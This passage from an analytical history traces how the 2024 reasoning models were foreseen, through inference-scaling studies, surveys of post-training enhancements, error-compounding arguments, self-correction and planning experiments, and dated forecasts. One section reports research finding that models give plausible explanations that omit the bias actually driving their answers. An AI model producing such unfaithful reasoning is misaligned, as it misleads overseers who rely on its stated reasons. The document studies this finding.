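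The prediction about availability was half right. OpenAI put o1-preview on sale at once, and by charging for the hidden tokens it could sell slow, expensive answers to people who wanted them while GPT-4o still served everyone else. However, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI competition, pointed out that OpenAI had fixed the product at one thinking-time setting. Customers could not choose the setting that produced OpenAI's best AIME score, which took 1,000 ranked attempts per problem.

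### Later work on the same trade

The 2023 estimate was still used as a rule of thumb two years later. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) calls it the popular model of inference scaling and simplifies it so that doubling training compute makes up for halving inference compute.

Later researchers have asked how a developer should train a model that will make many attempts. Snell and colleagues (2024) had compared extra inference with larger models, but took the trained models as given. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, chose the training and the number of attempts together. Their formula for a model's loss, a measure of error, is

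L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. The other letters are constants fitted to data, and α and β here are unrelated to the exchange rate above. Training takes about 6ND operations and inference about 2Nk per token, so under a fixed inference budget, halving the model's size allows twice as many attempts.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 small models. Under the fitted formula, the best models were much smaller, and trained on far more text, than under the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. They then compared real models with equal training and inference budgets. On arithmetic problems with several steps, a 37-million-parameter model reached 57.9%, while the best model trained by the usual rule, with 901 million parameters, reached 18.4%. The inference budget allowed the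 small model 27 attempts and the large one just one. The smaller, longer-trained models did better on all eight tasks, and still did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

These scores are pass@k, so they assume a perfect checker, as the most generous estimates of 2023 did. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the law covers only separate attempts, with no term for the length of a chain. Long chains also need memory access that a count of operations leaves out, because a model rereads its stored results for the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. *Kinetics* (2025) criticises earlier work on inference scaling for largely ignoring this memory access. If that criticism is right, 20,000 tokens in one chain use more computing resources than the same number spread over 100 short answers, and the exchange rate for a model like o1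 is somewhat worse than one calculated from operations alone.

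## The 2023 argument that cheap improvements after training would bring large gains

Extra thinking time was only one way to improve a model after training. By late 2023 developers were also teaching models to use calculators and web browsers, fine-tuning them on better data, and running them inside programs that split a task into parts. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed fourteen such techniques, which they called post-training enhancements. They found most brought large gains for very little computation, and predicted more would follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later called such gains "unhobbling". A forecaster who accepted the argument could have expected something about as valuable as o1 without knowing how it would work.

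### Converting gains into training compute

Ten more points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten more points on a quiz. To compare improvements on different tests, Davidson and colleagues asked how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They called this factor the compute-equivalent gain and defined it in four steps.

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its score without the enhancement.
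2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same C and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K from 9.6% to 29.9%. Google trained all the PaLM models on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, took about nine times as much compute but scored only 17.9% without the technique. Reaching 29.9% without it would therefore take more than nine times the training compute, so the gain is over 9.

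We can't tell from these scores how far the gain exceeds the lower bound. If every ninefold increase in compute added another 8 points or so, the gain would be about 200, but extrapolating from two points is unreliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so in many cases they could give only a lower bound, which depends on the models the original researchers tested. Solved examples in the prompt and a trained verifier are both rated "over 26" because in each case a GPT-3 model with 6 or 7 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion, and that comparison could not give a higher bound however well the technique worked.

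The 2023 estimate for process supervision came from a line fitted to scores against the logarithm of training compute. A verifier trained on graded steps did about 8 points better than one trained on final answers, while a model with 200 times more training compute did 20 points better. Process supervision was therefore equivalent to about 8 times more training compute, or 200^(8/20).

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
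|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Process-based feedback for a verifier | About 8 in mathematics | 0.001% | 1 |
| Cleaned scientific text with majority voting | Over 2,000 on two mathematics tests, over 6 on two others | 10% | Over 64, over 16 |
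| Training on self-generated programming puzzles | Over 22 in programming | 0.04% | 1 |
| Tree search by an agent that tests its own code | Over 10 in programming | None | 80 |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the gains in the survey were above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, published under the same title, gives a typical range of 5 to 30. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's training compute at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, and process-based feedback, at 0.001%, would cost $500. These figures leave out human labour. At five seconds each, OpenAI's 800,000 step labels would take more than 1,100 hours.

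### Why the largest numbers mean least

The figure of over 2,000, for Minerva, rests on a fitted line, though it looks like another lower bound. Direct comparison supports only "over 67", because the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, beat the largest PaLM. Fitting a line to PaLM's scores gave a gain of 2,400 on one of the two tests and 1,200,000 on the other, MATH. Davidson and colleagues called some of these values implausibly high.

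A gain measured in equivalent training can be very large because the enhancement is powerful or because extra training does little for that task. PaLM improved slowly on competition problems as it grew, so any real improvement counted as a vast amount of extra training. On GSM8K, where size helped PaLM more, the same combination of clean data and voting was equivalent to 6 times as much training. The figure of 3,900 for following instructions has a different problem, because it measures how often people preferred the model's answers, and OpenAI had trained the model to produce answers that people prefer.

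The earlier estimate for chain-of-thought prompting was inflated because Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which made it a weak comparison. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate with later models of 52 and 175 billion parameters, and the gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. Most of these tests had little to do with mathematics, so the lower figures don't refute the earlier ones, but they do show that the gain depends heavily on the test.

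The method failed on the eighth test, the set of algebra problems from 2017. Writing out steps raised the larger model's score by more than ten percentage points, but the method estimated a gain of 0.05, which would mean that writing out steps was as harmful as losing 95% of the training compute. The estimate was wrong because the larger model did worse than the smaller one without written steps, so the fitted line sloped the wrong way.

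### Was the technique behind o1 in the survey?

None of the enhancements was reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Reinforcement learning appears twice, in OpenAI's WebGPT, which answers questions using a web browser, and InstructGPT, which follows instructions. In both, the reward came from a model that predicted which answer people would prefer, not from a program that checked whether a chain of reasoning had reached the right answer.

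The closest match in the survey is its row on programming puzzles, which covers a 2022 experiment by Patrick Haluptzok and colleagues. A model wrote puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter ran the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those that worked. The improved model then wrote more puzzles and solutions. STaR, which the survey omits, uses nearly the same loop, but with written arguments instead of programs. Training on the puzzles improved the smallest model more than making it 22 times larger would have. However, the score counted a puzzle as solved if any of 100 attempts was right, and the models used for comparison had no extra training in programming.

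The check itself mattered a good deal. In a separate test, a small model's score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when it trained on all of a larger model's solutions, and to 38.2% when the interpreter had first removed the wrong ones. This was good evidence for claim 3, that training on checked answers improves a model, at least in programming. But Davidson and colleagues classed the experiment as an example of better data, alongside cleaning up scientific papers, and did not single it out in their survey as the technique to watch.

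### From past gains to future ones

Davidson and colleagues expected further improvement for three main reasons. Researchers kept improving on earlier enhancements, as they had when they moved from grading final answers to grading individual steps. Researchers could also combine techniques. Finally, larger models often benefited more than small ones, so each new generation of models would make further enhancements practical.

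They thought majority voting and picking the highest-scored answer might bring only one-off gains, because there may not be a much better way to choose among attempts. They saw more room for progress in tools, prompts, agents and methods of generating training data. o1 is closest to the last category, but that category also includes many techniques that have nothing to do with long chains of thought.

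The argument is weakest on how the gains combine. Many enhancements help in only one domain. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Even within mathematics, multiplying the gains from solved examples, written steps, a verifier and graded steps gives 26 × 9 × 26 × 8, or nearly 50,000. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the true total would be much lower, but few researchers had tested enhancements both separately and together.

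The sample was also biased. Researchers publish techniques that work, usually on the tests where they work best, so a survey of published enhancements is weak evidence of how often attempts succeed. Company insiders also see the failures and minor successes. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as describing how often frontier companies find improvements of different sizes. Gains of a factor of about 1.2 are frequent, gains of about 2 occur sometimes, and gains of about 10 come only "every once in a while". He was speaking of algorithmic improvements in general, but his description suggests that tenfold gains are rarer than they appear in the survey.

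### An attempt at a trend

The survey gave no rate of progress, which anyone trying to predict a date would need. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate that rate for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*.

They first lowered each gain to what it might be on an "average task". WebGPT's gain in answering questions, for example, went from 20 to 8, and chain-of-thought prompting was set at 3, between its two earlier estimates. They then combined techniques of the same type by multiplying the larger gain by the smaller one raised to a power below 1. Solved examples had a gain of 26, so adding chain of thought gave 26 × 3^0.5, or 45. By October 2023 the combined gains were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for agents and other scaffolding, and 16 for tools.

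To combine the types, they multiplied the largest total by the second largest raised to the power 0.6, the third largest raised to the power 0.6², and so on. They estimated a trend of one order of magnitude a year. With other powers they considered defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, the estimate ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year.

The overall totals are even less certain than the trend. Their formula and the October 2023 figures imply that all the enhancements together were equivalent to about 45,000 times more training compute. Changing the power to 0.3 lowers that to about 1,200, and changing it to 0.8 raises it to 2.4 million. The inputs have problems too. The total for data jumps from 30 to 134 when they add self-generated puzzles, even though they set that row's power to zero, which should have left the total unchanged.

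Lifland and colleagues described the work as containing a lot of guesswork, asked readers not to take the trend too seriously, and recommended that later research mostly track raw scores instead. They also doubted that gains could accumulate forever on one model, arguing that no enhancement would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

### What METR measured on GPT-4

The obvious remedy was to measure how enhancements changed a single model's performance. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published such an experiment in the same month. Its 195 tasks included repairing a misconfigured server, copying a simple web game and answering science questions with a browser. The models worked as agents, meaning a program let them repeatedly choose an action, such as running a command, and see the result.

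After its main training run alone, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed 30% when run in the same simple program. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a grader, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose among eight possible actions at every step. These additions raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

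OpenAI's own post-training therefore helped about as much as moving METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. By that rough measure, the post-training was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, which fits the survey's typical range and is far below 45,000. Even that estimate may be too high, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without this post-training.

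The experiment gave reason to doubt that the next large gain would come soon. METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it well for such work. The agents' scores had also levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, so more inference compute didn't help. That was evidence against claim 2 for the methods used at the time.

But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through a service that trains the model to imitate example answers. It could not apply reinforcement learning, so its results could not show what such training would do. This restriction also qualifies the idea that almost everyone can use cheap enhancements. Almost anyone can write a prompt, but only OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 on its own reasoning, however little the computation cost.

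### The safety buffer

Future enhancements pose a problem for safety testing, because a developer can test a model only with the techniques that exist at the time. A model that falls just short of a dangerous capability could gain it through a technique found six months later. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which protective measures such as restricting access start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. They gave Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks.

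METR's protocol for testing models includes a similar "safety margin", and its GPT-4 experiment was meant to help set its size. The buffer matters most when a developer publishes a model or someone steals it, since nobody can then stop others from enhancing it. A developer that keeps control can watch how people use the model and restrict access later, so it may need a smaller buffer.

### What the argument could predict

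Setting a safety buffer requires only an estimate of how large the next gains might be, and the 2023 argument estimated their size well. Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold gain for o1 is within the survey's typical range. Epoch AI also thought that reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. That is far less additional compute than training a model ten times larger would take, though it may be well above the survey's usual 1%.

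The argument was much weaker as a forecast of reasoning models. It implied that some cheap technique would probably bring a large gain, but it gave readers no more reason to expect o1 than to expect better agents or better use of tools. It also gave no date. Even a reliable trend of one order of magnitude a year would have fit one advance the size of o1 and a dozen small ones equally well.

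## Reasons to doubt it in 2022 and 2023

A forecaster could expect some inexpensive technique to bring a large gain without expecting it to be long chains of reasoning. A forecaster also had published reasons to doubt long chains in particular. Language models tended to go wrong in long answers, and experiments in 2023 found that they could not reliably spot their own mistakes.

### Errors that multiply

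Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Meta and New York University, argued that the trouble with long answers was built into the design. If each token has some probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) names a 2022 paper by LeCun as the most-cited source for the argument that errors compound exponentially in autoregressive models. LeCun's lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) give the formula and say the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

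If the error rate e is 1% per step, a model gets through ten steps without an error 90% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. It gets through a thousand steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Halving the error rate only doubles the number of steps it can complete with the same reliability. OpenAI told o1-preview's users to allow for 25,000 tokens. To have an even chance of producing that many without an error, a model could average only one error in about 36,000 tokens.

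The algebra is right, but as Miranda points out, it assumes that e is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. Dropping the last assumption changes the result completely. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong has a probability c of getting back on track at each step. Its chance of being on track after n steps is

s(n) = (1 − e) × s(n − 1) + c × (1 − s(n − 1))

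This no longer falls to zero. It settles at c ÷ (c + e). The table keeps e at 1%.

| Chance of repair at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

So the disagreement is about the size of c. LeCun's slides cite *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), whose proof already includes a term for recovery. *Faith and Fate* argued that c would be far smaller than e, because a model working from a wrong intermediate result could reach the right one only by luck. Its experiments supported this. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. GPT-3, fine-tuned on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, was nearly perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, and training it on written working did not help with those. In the written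 working, mistakes carried over from an earlier line were usually more common than new ones.

A defender of LeCun's argument, quoted in the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, argued that c would be so low because models learn by imitation. When ChatGPT analyses a chess game, it may write that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books don't contain this kind of mistake, so a model that learned from them has few examples of how to recover, and carries on as if the queen were gone. Teaching it to recover would take a vast collection of a model's own mistakes with corrections, which the commenter thought nobody would ever assemble. He added that people avoid the problem because they learn by acting and seeing what happens. Reinforcement learning gives a model much the same opportunity, because the model trains on its own attempts, including any in which it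 makes a mistake and recovers.

Another commenter thought LeCun was plainly wrong, because models already sometimes wrote a wrong answer and then corrected it. These corrections showed that c was above zero, but not that it was large enough to matter.

LeCun was roughly right about the models of 2023 but wrong that they needed a redesign. DeepSeek changed the training of R1, which still writes one token at a time. LeCun had been less absolute in conversation than on his slides. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls him telling the interviewer Lex Fridman that independent errors were a strong assumption. According to one listener's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he conceded that a planner or a chain of thought on top of the model could solve the problem. But PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*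 reports that he was still showing the "doomed" slide in September 2025, a year after o1.

Later evidence supports part of the worry. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's later steps became less accurate as researchers planted more errors in its earlier output, even with chain-of-thought prompting. Errors are therefore not independent, and their dependence can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

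### Asking a model to check its work

A model has to find a mistake before it can fix it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could do both without help. (A different Huang led the team that trained a model on its own majority answers in 2022.) The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. The table gives the percentage of right answers with and without the answer key.

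| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Reviews stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), GSM8K | 62.0 | 36.5 | not tested |

When the answer key determines whether a model is told to try again, the model can never change a right answer to a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice quiz, being told to try again is a strong hint. Without the answer key, every score fell. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed its answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer than to fix a wrong one.

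Some of the lost accuracy came from the prompts. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonsenseQA probably happened because the request for a review pushed it towards another plausible option. With a neutral request, GPT-4 Turbo, the best model available, lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1 point on CommonsenseQA, though the review still didn't improve its accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. The debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

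This was the best experimental reason to doubt that longer thinking would help, and it was right about the models of its day. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes a later study which found that leading models could not reliably spot mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases. But these experiments only prompted finished models, and none trained a model to check itself. A careful reader should therefore have lowered the odds of claim 2 for existing models and left the odds of claim 3 roughly unchanged.

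### Stacking blocks

Planning is a good test of long reasoning because one illegal move makes the whole plan invalid. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving coloured blocks one at a time to build a given stack. The 600 problems had only three to five blocks each. The prompt stated the rules, and a program checked every plan.

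With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 1% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 34%. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which GPT-4 also wrote out the position before and after each move, raised its score only to 36%. After fine-tuning on 1,000 problems with solutions, GPT-3 solved about 20%. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 solved theirs.

The researchers then renamed everything, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The puzzle was otherwise identical, and the new names would not affect an ordinary planning program. GPT-4's score fell to 4%. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning. They also reported that written steps made no significant difference here, which seems too harsh, since the number of problems solved rose from 26 to 54.

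Valmeekam and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they took 50 ordinary problems that GPT-4 had failed, had a program point out what was wrong with each plan, and let GPT-4 try again up to 15 times. It solved 41 of them, in fewer than four rounds on average, but only 5 of 50 problems with the renamed blocks. So when the names were familiar, GPT-4 could usually find a correct plan if something else found the errors. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as a reason to pair language models with outside checkers, which is the opposite of claim 4. One could also have taken it as a reason to train models on the plans that passed.

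The low scores were a fair description of GPT-4, and many experts drew a broader conclusion. LeCun (2023) wrote in October that bigger models and more data would not fix the weakness in reasoning and planning. In December, Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who thought that "pretty much" everybody agreed current language models were not a path to superintelligence, and that planning was the missing piece. Neither remark ruled out a new kind of training, but someone who surveyed expert opinion at the end of 2023 would not have expected a breakthrough in reasoning within a year.

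### Explanations that leave out the cause

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) raised the separate question of whether a model's written steps have much to do with its answer. When they arranged the examples in a multiple-choice prompt so that the right option was always (A), models tended to pick (A) on new questions even when it was wrong. The models' explanations were plausible but rarely mentioned the pattern.

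The finding was correct, but it was a weak argument against reasoning models. If part of a chain of thought has no effect on the answer, a longer chain might only add more such text. On arithmetic, however, the Google team behind chain-of-thought prompting had already found that reasoning written after the answer gave no benefit, so the steps had to be contributing something when they came first. Training that rewards right answers also works whether or not the explanation accurately describes how the model reached them. The finding matters more to people who want to read a chain of thought to learn why a model did something.

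### Reinforcement learning that found little new

The most direct test of the recipe came slightly later, in March 2024, with lukewarm results. Havrilla, Du and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on school word problems (*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They compared expert iteration (the loop STaR uses) with PPO, the usual method for training chatbots on human preferences. PPO updates the model continually as it writes new solutions. They also tested a third method, which did worse than expert iteration. The basic reward was 1 for a right final answer. The table gives the larger model's results on GSM8K, in per cent.

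| Training | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 48 | 84 |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration | 53 | 88 |
| Human solutions, then PPO | 51 | 85 |
| Human solutions, then PPO with a grader's rewards along the way | 50–51 | 81–83 |
| Two examples in the prompt, no training | 3 | 27 |
| Expert iteration without human solutions | 40 | 83 |
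| PPO without human solutions | 41 | 83 |

When training started from human solutions, the gain was about five points, and expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds. Havrilla and colleagues inferred that the models were hardly exploring, and that training made them more likely to produce solutions they could already find but didn't lead them to new ones. The researchers called better exploration fundamental to further progress, and named Tree of Thoughts and evolutionary algorithms as promising starts. A reader would have expected that progress to come from some kind of search.

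The results can also be read more hopefully. Before reinforcement learning, the model could solve 84% of the problems if it had 96 attempts, but only 48% with one. It could therefore have improved a lot without discovering anything new, and training still closed only a small part of that gap. Without human solutions, the share of problems it could solve at least once rose from 27% to 83%. That seems to be more than better use of what it already knew, though some of the rise may come from learning the expected format. Rewards from a grader made little difference to final accuracy, which was early evidence for claim 4.

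The setup also limited exploration. PPO training collapsed after a hundred or so updates unless the researchers penalized the model for drifting away from its starting point. PPO and expert iteration each trained for about a day. The conclusion was sound for small models on school problems, but it was a poor guide to what DeepSeek's much stronger model would do with similar rewards. The paper appeared after the end of 2023, so it cannot count against a forecast made that year. It does show that a capable team could get these results six months before o1-preview and still not foresee o1.

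### What else looked like the next step

In 2023 reinforcement learning on chains of thought was one bet among several, and the others had good evidence behind them too.

Larger training runs had the best record of improving models. GPT-4 solved about 34 times as many Blocksworld problems as GPT-3, while having a model write out its steps added one percentage point. A forecaster comparing those results would have expected more improvement from a larger model, GPT-5, than from written-out reasoning.

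Agents got the most publicity. AutoGPT, a free program released in spring 2023, used GPT-4 to divide a goal into tasks and work through them in a loop. Compounding errors are a serious problem for such a program, because it may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks the result.

Tree search had produced the most striking single result, on the Game of 24, and had already worked in AlphaGo. But Epoch AI describes attempts before 2024 to add Monte Carlo tree search to language models as only modestly successful. Step graders had produced OpenAI's record on MATH, and the company had collected 800,000 human labels for them, which suggests it planned to use them.

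LeCun wanted systems that learn how the world works, largely from video, and plan by predicting the results of their actions. In slides from March 2024, he advised researchers to abandon generative models and to use reinforcement learning only as a fallback when planning fails.

After o1, it is easy to pick out scratchpads, STaR and the Hex experiments as its precursors, but people rarely look for the precursors of ideas that lost out. If tree search had won out instead, AlphaGo, Libratus and Tree of Thoughts would have looked like at least as convincing a series of precursors.

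Suppose that reinforcement learning on chains of thought and the four rivals that built on existing language models each had a 30% chance of bringing a large gain in reasoning by the end of 2024. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed was 83%, even though the probability for any particular one was still 30%. The real chances were surely not independent, since all five approaches relied on the same underlying models, so the 83% should be somewhat lower. Someone who remembers being fairly sure in 2023 that "something like o1" was coming may be remembering their confidence that at least one of the five would succeed. Epoch AI recalls that researchers had long suspected reinforcement learning could be the key to much better reasoning, but they could have suspected this while giving it only a 30% chance.

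## Who wrote it down before o1, 2021–2024

Dated statements are more reliable than such memories. Between August 2021 and July 2024, several people wrote that language models would think for longer before answering, or that a company was working on it. Some reasoned from public evidence. Others worked at an AI company or repeated what an insider had told them, so their statements can't show what an outside forecaster could have worked out.

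### A scenario from August 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote the earliest detailed statement. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he went through each year from 2022 to 2026, asking what would plausibly follow from the year before. He published it a few months before Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting and more than a year before ChatGPT.

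In his version of 2022, programmers start linking several calls to a language model into what he calls a bureaucracy. If someone asks for a USB stick, one part of the system interprets the request and passes it to another, which compares prices and places the order. By 2024, some bureaucracies write a "stream of consciousness", in which each run of the model leaves notes for the next. The results are disappointing even after fine-tuning, because the models drift off topic and end up producing gibberish.

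His 2025 goes better, with AI systems learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances, as well as human experts do. Developers achieve this by making a large language model one component of a bureaucracy and tuning the whole system with reinforcement learning. Researchers lose interest in making models bigger and focus on making them run longer before they answer, using bureaucracies of various designs. In 2026, developers use the same technology to build useful assistants, which they train on more and more games.

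Kokotajlo's forecast was impressive: three years before o1, he foresaw a move from larger models to longer thinking, with reinforcement learning to make it work. But his scenario was misleading on claim 4, that a single stream of text is enough. In the scenario, models fine-tuned to write one long stream of text, which is a fair description of o1, disappoint in 2024, and a system of many parts succeeds a year later. His description of 2024 fitted the public models well until September, when OpenAI released o1-preview.

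He was also wrong about the training. In an interview with Asterisk magazine, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo called his idea of training language models on games "totally wrong". Companies instead built training environments out of mathematics, coding and web research problems. AI did get good at Diplomacy, but in 2022, when Meta's program Cicero, which Noam Brown helped build, placed in the top 10% of human players. Kokotajlo recalls, however, that its makers kept it anonymous because opponents who knew it was an AI might have exploited it. Brown told Latent Space that a separate reasoning system steered Cicero's language model. Anyone who expected later systems to work like Cicero would have had another reason to doubt claim 4.

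Kokotajlo told Collier that he had simply kept asking for the obvious next step. If a model can predict text, developers can train it to generate text, which makes it a chatbot. They can then train it to write a lot of text and work gradually towards a better answer. The next step is to have several models call on one another and review one another's work. He thought he had been lucky to get the exact years right.

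In the same interview he said he had basically called the transitions from text predictors to text generators, then to chain of thought and to agents, and roughly when they would happen. This is generous for chain of thought, because in his 2021 text the long stream of notes fails in the year when it actually succeeded.

Kokotajlo was a well-connected outsider in 2021, and OpenAI hired him about a year later. He thanked Jonathan Uesato, who later led DeepMind's comparison of grading answers with grading steps, for influencing the scenario. He also remembers acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him it seemed "about right". This suggests that people inside the companies found the general direction plausible, though not that they agreed with any particular sentence.

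### How others graded it

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) lists and grades 35 predictions from the scenario's first three years. It marks 7 of 9 fully right for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. In total, 19 were right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong, though the post's own totals give 8 partly right or ambiguous and 6 wrong. One reader did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition. Vague predictions, such as that hype would build in 2022, counted as much as precise ones.

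The grader thought that Kokotajlo had predicted technology better than its effects on society, and that he tended to underestimate what models would be able to do. Two of his worst errors were predicting that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that the hype would fade. We can learn little about o1 from the grading, because the passage about making models run longer is part of his forecast for 2025, which the grader did not cover.

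Scott Alexander was more enthusiastic about Kokotajlo's forecast. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, before listing some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024, AI mastered Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the expected wave of AI propaganda did not come. Alexander was working with Kokotajlo on a new scenario, so his praise is not independent. His list also omits the disappointing notes-to-self, the most important miss for the history of reasoning models.

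Thane Ruthenis (2025) credited the scenario with predicting the reasoning paradigm, and added that he could not have come close to predicting any of it himself in 2021, when by his own account he barely knew how deep learning worked. In an earlier forum post, he had called the idea behind o1 obvious by 2022. The two views are compatible, but they show how much someone's sense of what was obvious depends on when they began to follow the subject. Ruthenis asked Kokotajlo whether the skill lay in making unusually good predictions or in looking at the right things while few others were. Kokotajlo answered that the best way he knows to make unusually good predictions is to look at the right things early and then make fairly basic extrapolations.

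### AlphaGo's methods and language models, 2023

By 2023, people who had worked on game-playing AI were saying publicly that they wanted to apply its methods to language models. In February, while still at Meta, Brown told Imbue that companies were working hard to scale up training while the inference cost stayed fixed. He thought somebody should fill this gap.

In June 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Wired that his engineers were building a large language model called Gemini and would combine it with techniques from AlphaGo to give it abilities such as planning (*Google DeepMind’s CEO Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT*). The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* names the techniques as reinforcement learning and tree search.

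Hassabis knew what his own staff were trying, so his June interview was better evidence than an outsider's guess, but it was also publicity for an unfinished product. When Google released Gemini in December, its best-known result, 90.0% on a broad multiple-choice exam, came from a kind of vote over 32 chains of thought. This technique refined the method from 2022 and had little to do with AlphaGo.

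When Brown joined OpenAI in July 2023, he wrote on Twitter that he would try to make the methods he had used in poker and Diplomacy truly general. If he succeeded, he said, there might one day be language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4. He accepted that inference might become 1,000 times slower and more expensive, but asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

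This is the clearest early public statement of claim 2, that more inference compute keeps improving accuracy, and it extends well beyond games, as claim 5 requires. It gave no date or method. Two months before hiring Brown, whose whole career was about the value of thinking time, OpenAI had published its work on 800,000 graded steps of mathematical reasoning. A careful outsider could have concluded from the two together that OpenAI was serious about longer reasoning, but Brown's record would have suggested that search would provide it.

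Brown was one of the most public supporters of longer thinking, but in private he had doubts about claim 6, the date. He told Latent Space about a conversation with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Brown argued that larger training runs would become unaffordable before they led to superintelligence, so the field needed a way to make models reason. Sutskever agreed. Brown thought finding one would take a long time because it was a big unanswered research question, while Sutskever thought it might not be that hard.

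Latent Space also mentions a project called GPT-Zero, in which Sutskever reportedly explored inference compute in 2021, but notes that nobody has confirmed it. If the story is true, OpenAI had been working on inference compute since about the time of Kokotajlo's scenario. Outsiders could not have used this information at the time.

### Q*, November 2023

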